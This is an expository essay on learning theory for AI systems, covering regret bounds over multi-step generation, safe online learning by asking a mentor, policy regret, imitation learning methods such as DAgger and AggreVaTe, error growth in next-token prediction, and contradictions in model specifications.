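Doron-Arad and colleagues study a model of text generation in which a generator adds s symbols and the last one is its answer. Running the generators for longer, which means increasing s, changes the class. Each generator gives one final-answer rule for each value of s, so a larger s doesn't increase the number of rules, but it can make them harder to learn. Whether it also brings a particular target into the class depends on what the generators can compute.

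If the rules for single steps have dimension d, the rules for the final answer after s steps have dimension at most of order d log(ds). To prove this, Doron-Arad and colleagues start with a complete tree of depth m for the final answers. They replace each question in the tree with a tree of all the ways a generator could continue for s steps, which gives a larger tree of depth ms. Each of the original tree's 2^m paths corresponds to a different path through the larger tree that some generator follows. But a class of dimension d can follow at most (ms)^(2d) paths through a tree of that depth. So 2^m ≤ (ms)^(2d), which limits m to order d log(ds).

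For large s, this gives the earlier regret bound of order √(Td log s). Increasing s from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log s, so the bound rises by a factor of only √2.

For some classes the dimension does grow this fast. Doron-Arad and colleagues build one from about s^d generators. Each generator adds the usual symbol almost everywhere and an unusual one at random about once in s times. A learner predicting single steps can guess the usual symbol, and each mistake then eliminates all but about 1/s of the generators, so about d mistakes are enough. But over s steps, a sizeable share of the generators will have added an unusual symbol somewhere, so both final answers are common. A correction to the final answer therefore eliminates only a constant fraction of the generators, and the learner may need about d log s mistakes to find the right one.

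Other classes don't become harder to learn as the number of steps grows. If each generator is a linear rule that weighs the last n symbols, the best mistake bound is of order n² for any number of steps, whether or not the learner sees the intermediate symbols. However, under a standard computational hardness assumption, an efficient learner can keep its mistakes to a polynomial number if it sees those symbols, but not from the final answers alone.

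These bounds assume that a generator always continues the same text in the same way. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and Doron-Arad and colleagues show that randomness can make long reasoning much harder to learn from. They construct two random generators for which a learner's regret on single steps stays bounded for ever. If the learner sees only the last of s symbols, its regret can be of order 2^s over about 4^s rounds. For s = 11, that is regret of order 2,000 over about 4 million rounds.

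## What can still go wrong when regret is low?

Over the whole run, a low-regret learner makes nearly as few mistakes as the best hypothesis in its class would have made on the same questions. The regret bound doesn't limit how many mistakes that hypothesis makes or how much harm a single mistake can do. It also doesn't cover questions that would have come up if the learner had behaved differently. The bound applies to a long series of changing predictors, whereas a developer usually has to choose a single one to release.

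### A thousand failures a day

If people use a system a billion times a day, and the best version the developer could reach fails once in a million uses, even that version fails 1,000 times a day.

Suppose also that the developer uses exponential weights to choose among a million candidate versions. If the learning rate suits the length of the run, Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits the learner's failures to at most M + √(2M ln N) + ln N.

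| Length of run | Failures of the best version | Learner's expected extra failures, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 | 180 |
| One year | 365,000 | 3,190 |
| Ten years | 3,650,000 | 10,056 |

The extra failures become negligible, but the best version's thousand failures a day continue. After a year, they make up more than 99% of the failures that the bound allows. If one of the million versions were right on every use, Halving would make at most 19 mistakes in total.

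A regret bound can at least help the developer discover this floor. The learner's failures can't exceed the best version's by more than the bound, so if they far exceed the bound itself, even the best version in the class must fail often. If the learner has failed 368,000 times in a year, then, apart from luck in its random draws, every version would have failed about 365,000 times or more on the same uses. Choosing more carefully among the versions would hardly help, so the developer needs a different class. This only works if someone notices and counts the failures.

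Whether a thousand failures a day are acceptable depends on what happens when the system fails. A thousand clumsy sentences do little harm, but a thousand wrong drug doses could kill people.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Regret adds up losses over all rounds, so a single disaster may barely change the average loss. Suppose a learner runs for a million rounds and departs from the safe action in 1,000 of them, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time. Its expected loss is only one catastrophe per 100,000 rounds, but its chance of making all 1,000 departures without one is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

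Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply the payoffs from each round instead of adding them. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner can act by itself or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

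Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, which is much stricter than requiring average regret per round to approach zero. They also want the learner to become self-sufficient, with the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaching zero.

The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life we find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It needs another way to tell which actions are safe, so Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If the learner is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is usually a good guide to a 3.1 mm spot.

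Even with this assumption, in the general case the learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than T. There are then cases where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the situations, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in any other, so the learner can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked. The danger is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so the payoffs never jump and local generalization holds.

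For example, if L = 1 and there are a million rounds with random situations, 10,000 sections and at most 1,000 questions to the mentor, the learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It therefore guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and the average risk is one in 40,000. The learner's chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

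The number of sections must be between the number of questions and T. If every round had its own section, the dangers would be so small that even a learner that was always wrong would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% when L is 1.

### When asking for help works

The class of possible mentors in that proof becomes more complex without limit as T grows. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy, the rule that gives the mentor's action in each situation, belongs to a class that the learner knows and could learn online. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations drawn from distributions that are not too concentrated in any one place.

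The learner runs exponential weights over the policies in the class, or over a finite set that approximates them. It asks the mentor in a small, random share of rounds and updates the weights only in those rounds. It also asks whenever its situation is unfamiliar, meaning too far from every stored situation in which the mentor took the action the learner is about to take.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor, and the rule about unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each departure. Together they make the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. For a longer run, the learner applies a stricter standard of familiarity from the start, so the total risk can be smaller even over more rounds.

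In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to environments where actions change what happens later and nobody resets the learner. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the learner can't tell them apart until it has tried one, and it can't undo that choice.

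Regret now compares two runs from the same start, so it includes the harm from situations the learner gets itself into. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1. The proof splits regret into the harm from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have reached and the harm from acting worse than the mentor in the situations the learner reaches. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem, where regret is measured by adding up the danger. Because that regret shrinks towards zero, total regret still grows more slowly than T.

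The learner may need a great deal of help. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the learner asks the mentor on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions over T rounds. Ignoring constants, for a million rounds that is 3% of rounds when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. According to the 2025 paper, the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also requires a perfect measure of the distance between situations, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an unsolved problem in machine learning.

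Both papers assume that the mentor's policy is in the learner's class, which is the realizability assumption applied to the mentor instead of to an ideal rule. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the learner is only guaranteed to be almost as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

The proofs depend heavily on the assumption that the mentor is in the class. If it is, few mistakes relative to the best policy means few departures from the mentor. If it isn't, even the best policy may depart from the mentor in a fixed share of rounds. Each departure under the 2025 algorithm can add a danger of up to L·T^(−1/(n+1)), so the total danger could grow like T^(n/(n+1)), and the bound would no longer guarantee anything. This doesn't prove that such a learner would cause a catastrophe. Even with the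 mentor in the class, the 2025 paper finds ordinary regret bounds of about √T too weak for its final result and uses Littlestone's mistake bound instead.

A learner can also respond to doubt by stopping. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that imitates an expert and may abstain when conditions change. The learner compares a base policy with other policies, called validators, that should reveal when the base policy is no longer trustworthy. If the expert is outside the class, the class may contain no policy that agrees with all the expert's recorded actions. The learner then uses the policy with the fewest disagreements as its base and penalises validators that disagree with this base policy on the training data. Without the penalty, it would stop too often on that data. However, the guarantee against stopping too late still concerns policies in the class, and it weakens for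 policies that fit the training data worse than the base policy.

### When the questions depend on the answers

Standard regret compares the learner with other rules on the questions the learner actually received, even though other answers might have led to other questions. For example, if a tutoring program explains fractions badly, its pupils come back confused, and a better program would never have had to deal with that confusion.

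Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to account for an adversary that reacts to the learner's actions. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed the best alternative from the start, with the adversary reacting to that alternative. The simplest alternatives repeat one action every round. If the adversary ignores the learner's actions, policy regret and standard regret are the same.

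Arora and colleagues study bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. They prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the adversary can base its losses on all of the learner's past actions.

The proof depends only on the learner's first action. Suppose this action is y with probability p > 0. The adversary assigns zero loss in the first round. If the first action was y, it assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, it assigns zero loss in every later round. The learner's expected total loss is p(T − 1), but it would have been zero if the learner had always chosen an action other than y.

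If there are two actions and the learner flips a fair coin to make its first choice, its expected total loss over a million rounds is about 500,000. Standard regret is still zero, because within each round every action has the same loss. More feedback wouldn't help, since the damage happens before the learner receives any.

This is another form of the Heaven or Hell problem. The learner in the 2025 paper avoids it by asking for help. It always asks in the first round because it has no earlier situations to compare with.

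An algorithm can even achieve low standard regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary gives every option a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating that action loses as much as possible, but so does every alternative on the same sequence, so the learner's regret stays bounded.

Policy regret can be sublinear if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. Arora and colleagues adapt any low-regret bandit algorithm to this case by grouping the rounds into batches of length τ. The adapted algorithm repeats one action throughout each batch, then gives the original algorithm the batch's average loss as the loss for a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always played it.

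If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the rounds at the start of each batch when the loss still depends on the previous batch's action. Longer batches shrink this term but give the original algorithm fewer chances to learn. With R(J) = √J, m = 1 and a million rounds, batches of 100 give a bound of 20,100, or about 2% of the rounds. The best batch length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) when R(J) is of order √J. The result applies when old mistakes eventually stop affecting the loss, so it doesn't cover irreversible harm.

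Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that low policy regret and low standard regret can be incompatible. This happens in a small game where the learner either shares or grabs in each round, and its opponent treats it well only if it shared in the previous round.

| Learner's previous action | Payoff for sharing now | Payoff for grabbing now |
|---|---|---|
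| Shared | 0.6 | 1 |
| Grabbed | 0 | 0.2 |

A learner that always shares earns 0.6 per round, while one that always grabs soon earns only 0.2. But whatever happened in the previous round, grabbing earns at least 0.2 more than sharing in the current one. No learner can therefore keep both its standard regret and its policy regret sublinear. Each round of sharing adds at least 0.2 to its standard regret against always grabbing, so keeping that regret sublinear means grabbing in almost every round, which gives a policy regret of about 0.4T. A learner that shares often enough to keep its policy regret sublinear does so in a substantial fraction of rounds, and its standard regret then grows linearly.

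The 2018 paper argues that such conflicts depend on how the opponent behaves. If both players use stable low-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves would change its choices only a little. Exponential weights is stable because each round changes the weights only slightly. Against a stable opponent, a brief change of action would have produced a sequence close to the one that occurred. The opponent in the sharing game is not stable, since a single grab completely changes the learner's prospects in the next round.

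A developer can't tell whether low standard regret is enough without knowing how users respond to the system. If users would have made the same requests whatever the system did, low regret means that the system did almost as well as the best fixed hypothesis in its class would have done.

### The version that ships

Developers usually stop training and release a fixed system. A regret bound doesn't apply directly to that system, because the bound covers a sequence of predictors, each used for one round. A learner could predict well for 8,000 rounds and then produce a final predictor that is always wrong. Its regret over those rounds would be the same, because it never used the final predictor in any of them.

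If the questions come independently from a fixed distribution, we can get around this by choosing one of the earlier predictors at random. The learner produced each predictor before seeing the question on which it was used, so its chance of error on that question is its true error rate. The expected error rate of a randomly chosen predictor is therefore the learner's expected number of mistakes divided by T, which is at most

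(error rate of the best hypothesis) + (regret bound)/T.

*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument in one line. For the nine thresholds and the interval from 3 to 6, with random questions, a predictor chosen this way after 8,000 rounds has an expected error rate of at most 26.2%, the same limit that applies to the learner.

Random choice ignores which predictors did well. In *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile instead score each predictor on all the questions that came after the learner produced it, then add a penalty that is larger when fewer questions remained. They choose the predictor with the lowest score, which is, with high probability, about as good as the average or better. Littlestone's earlier method tested all the predictors on separate data, which this method does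 not need.

Another option, when the loss is convex, as with the squared error of a numerical forecast, is to average the predictors. The averaged predictor's loss is then never more than the average of the individual predictors' losses. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) states that if the regret over T rounds is R, the averaged predictor's expected loss exceeds the best hypothesis's by at most R/T.

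Counting mistakes on yes-or-no questions is different, because a majority vote can make more mistakes than any of the voters. Suppose three predictors answer three questions, and each is right on a different question and wrong on the other two. Each has an error rate of two thirds, but the majority is wrong every time. Averaging the internal settings of neural networks has no such guarantee either, because their loss isn't a convex function of those settings.

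Bhaskara and colleagues look for a rule that is never worse than random choice and is often better. Suppose there are two predictors, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each answers one fresh test question. Choosing between them at random gives an expected accuracy of 70%. Choosing the one that got its question right, and tossing a coin if they tied, gives 78%. For any two predictors, this rule improves on random choice by half the squared difference between their accuracies. Bhaskara and colleagues extend it to any number of predictors.

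The improvement over random choice requires independent tests. If the results of earlier tests can influence later predictors, as they do during online learning, any rule that does better than random choice in some cases does worse in others. A developer who wants the improvement therefore has to test the predictors on new questions after the run.

All these conversions also assume that the questions after release come from the same distribution as before. Suppose the developer freezes the threshold a = 3 after 8,000 questions, and users then start asking only about 7. The error rate jumps from 25% to 100% and stays there. A learner that kept updating would eventually switch to a = 9, which correctly answers 0 on 7. But a = 9 made 2,000 more mistakes than a = 3 on the first 8,000 questions, so the switch would take about 2,000 of the new questions.

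## What happens when a system is corrected on its own mistakes and the expert is outside its class?

The best-developed theory of correcting and retraining a system comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn tasks from an expert's demonstrations. The learner searches a class of policies for one that acts like the expert. If the expert's policy is in the class, enough rounds of correction bring the disagreements down towards zero. If it isn't, corrections can still greatly reduce the disagreements, but only to a level that depends on the class. In some cases, corrections lead the learner to a disastrous policy even though the class contains a safe one.

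### Copying the expert

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the expert and trains a policy to predict the expert's actions. The policy learns only about situations the expert encountered. A mistake may lead it into a situation the expert never encountered, where it is likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, whereas mistakes that didn't lead to further mistakes would add only about Tε.

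One example is a learner that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training, the previous item is always correct. In use, it is the learner's own last prediction, so an error persists until another error reverses it. A learner with a 1% error rate in training makes about 29 mistakes on average in a sequence of 100 items, instead of one.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows.

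1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy from the class to imitate those actions.
2. Let the new policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a final test.

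If a learner steering a car drifts towards the edge of the road, for example, the expert's answers show how to steer back. A recording of a good driver would contain few such recoveries. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations that never arise under later policies.

### The guarantee

DAgger's guarantee comes from treating each round of driving and correction as one round of online learning. Let π_i be the policy that the learner uses in round i, and let ℓ_i(π) be the average loss of any policy π on the situations that π_i got into. The loss measures disagreement with the expert. After N rounds, let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in the class, chosen in hindsight:

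ε_N = min over π of (1/N) · (ℓ_1(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)).

The learner's average regret, γ_N, is the difference between its own average loss and ε_N. So

(1/N) · (ℓ_1(π_1) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)) = ε_N + γ_N.

Each term on the left is one policy's loss on the situations that policy reaches. At least one term is no larger than the average, so at least one of the N policies has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the situations it reaches. Behaviour cloning has no such guarantee, because it measures the loss only on situations the expert reaches. If the expert takes some of the actions in early rounds, the bound has an extra term, which shrinks to zero as N grows.

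The argument works with any algorithm whose average regret tends to zero. DAgger always picks the policy that best fits all the past data, a strategy called "follow the leader". This strategy is deterministic, so by Cover's argument it can't guarantee low regret if the loss counts mistakes. Ross and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere. The average regret then falls about as fast as 1/N.

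A low imitation loss also limits the cost of the task itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, and extend the learner's control by one step at a time. An extension raises the cost only if the learner departs from the expert at that step, and then by at most u on average. After T extensions the learner controls everything, so its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

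uT(ε_N + γ_N).

If the expert can quickly recover from any mistake, u is a small constant and the excess grows in proportion to T. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

### The part that more rounds don't shrink

ε_N accounts for the whole effect of the expert being outside the class. It is zero if the class contains the expert's policy and that policy is deterministic. Running more rounds or using a better online learning algorithm reduces only γ_N.

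Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, u is 1, and the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert 2% of the time. If the average regret after N rounds is 1/N, the guarantee changes with N as follows.

| Rounds N | Excess cost allowed by the class | Excess cost allowed by regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 20.1 |

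Correction helps a great deal in the first hundred rounds but hardly at all in the next ten thousand. A developer who saw only the early progress might expect the system to eventually stop failing.

The value of ε_N also depends on which situations the learner visits. If the class is the thresholds and the expert's policy is the interval from 3 to 6, ε_N is a quarter when the learner visits all eight numbers equally often, but zero when it never visits 7 or 8. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, count this as a weakness of the guarantee, because without further assumptions the size of ε_N can't be known in advance. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that, for every possible mix of situations, some policy in the class has a loss of at most ε.

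### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track floating in space, and the learner steered by a linear rule applied to the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image. With behaviour cloning, extra laps of data didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With an earlier interactive method, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, but after 15 rounds DAgger had produced a policy that never fell. The expert was probably outside the class, since the person's steering was presumably not an exact linear function of those pixels, but an imperfect copy was enough to keep the kart on the track.

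The mismatch was clearer in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of recent images. The behaviour-cloning policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped early and the data had no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies learned to get free, and travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, or 3,030 when the expert kept some control in early rounds. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, so Mario covered roughly 70% of the distance. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the shortfall came from the class and how much from limited training.

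In the handwriting test, a program read words one letter at a time, using its guess at each letter to help predict the next. It got 85.5% of letters right when trained with DAgger and 83.6% when trained with the previous letter always correct. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82%.

### A safe road that the learner never takes

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) shows the danger with a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to keep going straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a policy that drives off the cliff at once could have a low imitation loss.

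AggreVaTe learns from the expert's "cost-to-go", which is the total cost from some point onwards if the expert is in control. It lets the learner drive until a random moment, tries an action, then hands control to the expert and records the cost of the rest of the run. It trains the next policy to choose actions with low recorded costs. Going over the cliff now has a very high recorded cost, because even the expert can't recover from it. With many rounds, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T times a class term like ε_N, which now measures how much extra future cost the best policy's actions cause. The drawback is that each run gives the cost of only one action, whereas DAgger can get the expert's answer for every step.

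AggreVaTe can still fail badly if no policy in the class can match the expert. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short, narrow road runs between cliffs, and a longer road has no cliffs. The expert takes the short road safely, but every policy in the class would fall off it. Some of those policies could drive the long road safely. AggreVaTe favours the short road because the expert's future costs are lowest there, but those costs would apply to the learner only if it could drive like the expert from then on.

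Li and Zhang turn the example into a proof, using skiing instead of driving. A run has H steps, and the class contains only two policies.

| Skier | Choice at the start | What happens next | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Fast route | Skis it perfectly | 0 |
| Cautious policy | Easy route | Arrives safely but slowly | 1 |
| Ambitious policy | Fast route | Makes a catastrophic error | H − 1 |

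The two policies differ only at the start, where the ambitious policy agrees with the expert and the cautious one doesn't. If the cautious policy were ever on the fast route, it would make the same catastrophic error as the ambitious one. Their losses are therefore the same everywhere except at the start, whatever situations the data contain, and the ambitious policy's average loss is lower by 1/H in every round.

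Any learner with sublinear regret must then use the ambitious policy in all but a vanishing share of rounds. With H = 100, it settles on a cost of 99 per run when a cost of 1 was available. The same happens if the loss counts disagreements, as in DAgger. Low regret causes this failure, and more corrections make it more certain.

Policy regret measures this difficulty. The guarantee is based partly on the cautious policy's errors on a slope that this policy would never have entered by itself. On the ambitious policy's runs, both policies make the catastrophic error, so avoiding the slope does not improve the cautious policy's score. When each policy is evaluated on its own runs, the cautious one is better by H − 2.

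### Using the learner's own costs

When the class can't match the expert, Ross and Bagnell suggest reversing the roles of learner and expert. Their No-Regret Policy Iteration samples a situation the expert would reach, tries an action, and then lets the learner's current policy finish the run, so the recorded cost reflects what the learner can do. In the skiing example, the fast route has a cost of H − 1 and the easy route a cost of 1, so the learner chooses the easy route.

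This works in the example because the only decision that matters comes at the start, which the expert also passes through. In general, the method's guarantee depends on training in the situations that a good policy from the class would meet. The total cost exceeds that of any chosen policy in the class by at most a regret term plus

T · Q · D,

where Q is the largest possible future cost and D, which lies between 0 and 2, measures how much the training situations differ from those the chosen policy would meet. An expert who always takes the short road provides no practice on the long one. For a policy that takes the long road, D is then close to 2 and the bound is useless. Ross and Bagnell say that no known method can guarantee the right training situations.

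Li and Zhang leave a general solution as an open problem. They suspect it may be as hard as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from costs or rewards) with a class that may not contain the best policy. Few positive results exist for that kind of reinforcement learning.

### Newer methods

Li and Zhang's algorithms reduce the regret term. DAgger's theory requires a convex loss, which choosing between separate actions doesn't naturally provide. Their MFTPL-P handles such choices for any finite class of policies. In each round, it trains many copies of the policy on the data so far plus some randomly labeled situations, then averages them. The average changes little from one set of random labels to another, so the regret bound holds even though the next situations depend on the policy. The algorithm needs a supply of situations varied enough to cover those the policies might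 reach.

MFTPL-P uses on the order of u²H²/α² expert answers, ignoring other factors, to bring the regret part of the excess cost below a level α, compared with H⁴/α² for behaviour cloning. The class part of the bound does not change.

A practical version, Bootstrap-DAgger, trains each copy on a random resample of the data. Li and Zhang tested it on four simulated walking and running robots. With five copies, it did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning on every robot, except that DAgger matched it on one when the expert was in the class. The advantage was clearest when the networks were too small to represent the expert. Further tests showed that the improvement came from the situations that the averaged policy visited and the expert labelled, since averaging the final policy made little difference.

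*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also calls it impractical to assume that the expert is in the class. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that would get nearly as much reward as the expert under every reward function in some set. This method compares total reward over whole runs, so a policy that disagrees with the expert at one fork in the road won't necessarily score badly. How well the long road scores depends on which reward functions are in the set.

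*Learning When to Stop* measures the mismatch by the probability that a policy ever departs from the expert during a run. It calculates this probability in the training environment and in a changed one, and uses the larger of the two. The best policy in the class is the one that minimizes this number. The measure is demanding for long tasks, since a policy with an independent 0.1% chance of departing from the expert at each step has a 63% chance of departing at least once in 1,000 steps.

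### Errors in long texts

The same difficulty arises when language models generate long texts. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before any preference-based training, it is trained by next-token prediction, in which it learns to give a high probability to each token of existing texts given the tokens before it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as behaviour cloning. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the expert is whatever process produced the training texts.

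They compare the model's texts with the expert's using the squared Hellinger distance. If P(s) and Q(s) are the probabilities that the two give to a whole text s, the squared distance is

D² = the sum over all texts s of (√P(s) − √Q(s))².

D is 0 if the model and the expert always give the same probabilities and 2 if they never produce the same text. If we score texts for quality between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the expert's.

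When the expert is in the class, next-token prediction has no error growth with length. With n training texts and a class of |Π| models, the trained model satisfies

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million models and a million texts, D² is at most 0.00004 with 99% confidence, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. The reason is that the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole text's probability. Training on tokens is therefore the same as choosing the model that makes the whole texts most probable.

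When the expert is outside the class, length can matter a great deal. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the best model in the class can have D² of at most ε² while training picks one with D² of order

min(1, ε²H),

where H is the number of tokens. Let ε² be 0.0001 and H be 2,000. The best model has D = 0.01, so its average score is within one percentage point of the expert's on any measure of quality. The trained model can have D² of about 0.2, which is 2,000 times as large. Ignoring constant factors, D is then about 0.45, and on some measure of quality the model loses between 10 and 45 percentage points. At 10,000 tokens, ε²H reaches 1 and the guarantee is worthless.

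### Why training can pick the worse model

Training penalises a model by −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and these penalties add up over a long text. A model that predicts a few rare texts badly can therefore have a higher total penalty than one that is somewhat wrong about everything.

Suppose one prompt in 20,000 calls for a fixed text of 2,000 tokens, and all other prompts call for an answer that begins with "yes" or "no" equally often. The class contains two models.

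- Model A is perfect on ordinary prompts, but on the rare ones it gives each correct token a probability of only 10%.
- Model B is perfect on the rare prompts. On ordinary ones, it begins with "yes" 80% of the time instead of 50%, and is perfect after that.

Model A has D² = 0.0001, since it almost never produces the right text on the rare prompts and is exactly right on the others. Model B has D² of about 0.10, a thousand times as much. But A's extra penalty on a rare prompt is 2,000 · ln 10, or about 4,605, which averages to 0.230 over all prompts. B's extra penalty is lower, at 0.223, so with enough data, training picks B.

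With texts of 1,000 tokens, A's average extra penalty would halve to 0.115, and training would pick A, even though its behaviour on ordinary prompts would be the same. More data wouldn't change that choice, because the penalties are already averages over all prompts.

### What a different training method could do

The training texts contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a statistical method called the ρ-estimator. The model it selects has a D² of at most a constant times the best model's, plus an error that shrinks with more data. The method compares models in pairs on whole texts and limits how much any one text can count. Model A's failure on the rare prompts would then count at most once for each text, instead of once for each of 2,000 tokens, and A would beat B.

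The ρ-estimator isn't practical for large models, because it has to find the model that does best against its strongest competing model. Rohatgi and colleagues also improve next-token prediction itself, in one case by mixing the expert's token probabilities into the model's during training. This is possible when the expert is a larger model that a developer wants to copy into a smaller one. With this change, D² can still be about H times the best model's, up to logarithmic factors.

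Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a broad family of methods cannot avoid the factor H. The family includes any method that goes through the positions of the text in order and chooses the model's rule for each one using only the expert's rules up to that point and its own earlier choices. For some class, every such method has an expected D² of at least a constant times H times the best possible. They acknowledge two limits. The best model in their example has D² = 2^(−H), so at 2,000 tokens even H times that is far too small to notice. The class also has separate settings for every position, whereas real language models use the same settings throughout. The earlier result about ordinary next-token prediction has neither limit as stated, but it too concerns a worst case and doesn't show how often real training goes wrong this way.

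A cleverer method might avoid the barrier, but computing time then becomes the obstacle. Rohatgi and colleagues study simplified language models in which a linear score over fixed features determines each token's probability. Their result relies on the difficulty of learning parities with noise, which means finding a hidden pattern of bits from noisy clues. If this problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, and some cryptography depends on it, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant or to any of the factors covered by their theorem that grow more slowly than every fixed power of H. The theorem does not rule out a factor such as √H.

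When there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm can partly reduce the factor of H by learning the text in blocks of K tokens, treating each block as one unit. This lowers the factor to about H/K. For a text of 2,000 tokens and blocks of ten, the factor is about 200 instead of 2,000. The running time grows very quickly with K, so the blocks have to stay short.

These results concern learners that train on a fixed collection of texts. It is largely an open question whether correcting a model on its own texts would get past the barrier. The barrier already applies to forward training, an interactive method older than DAgger. This method trains a separate policy for each step, using the expert's corrections in the situations that the earlier policies produce.

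## Is the behaviour intended for a language model a single consistent target?

The class of all 256 functions on the eight points contains every rule that gives each point one answer. But suppose the person correcting the learner sometimes gives 1 at point 5 and sometimes 0. A function always gives the same answer at the same point, so none can match every correction, and enlarging the class doesn't help. If 70 of 100 corrections at point 5 are 1 and 30 are 0, the best function disagrees with 30 of them. The conflict may come from random slips by the corrector, or the intended behaviour may itself be inconsistent.

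Developers convey what they want from a language model through written rules and through people's judgments of its responses, and both can conflict.

### Rules that contradict each other

AI companies train their models using documents, called specifications or constitutions, that describe how the models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used requests that force a choice between two values to search for contradictions in these documents. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations, and had AI models write requests for them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Zhang and colleagues also generated versions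 in which the user already leans towards one of the values. This gave over 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. Each response then received a score from 0, if it strongly opposed a value, to 6, if it strongly favoured it. The spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in over 70,000.

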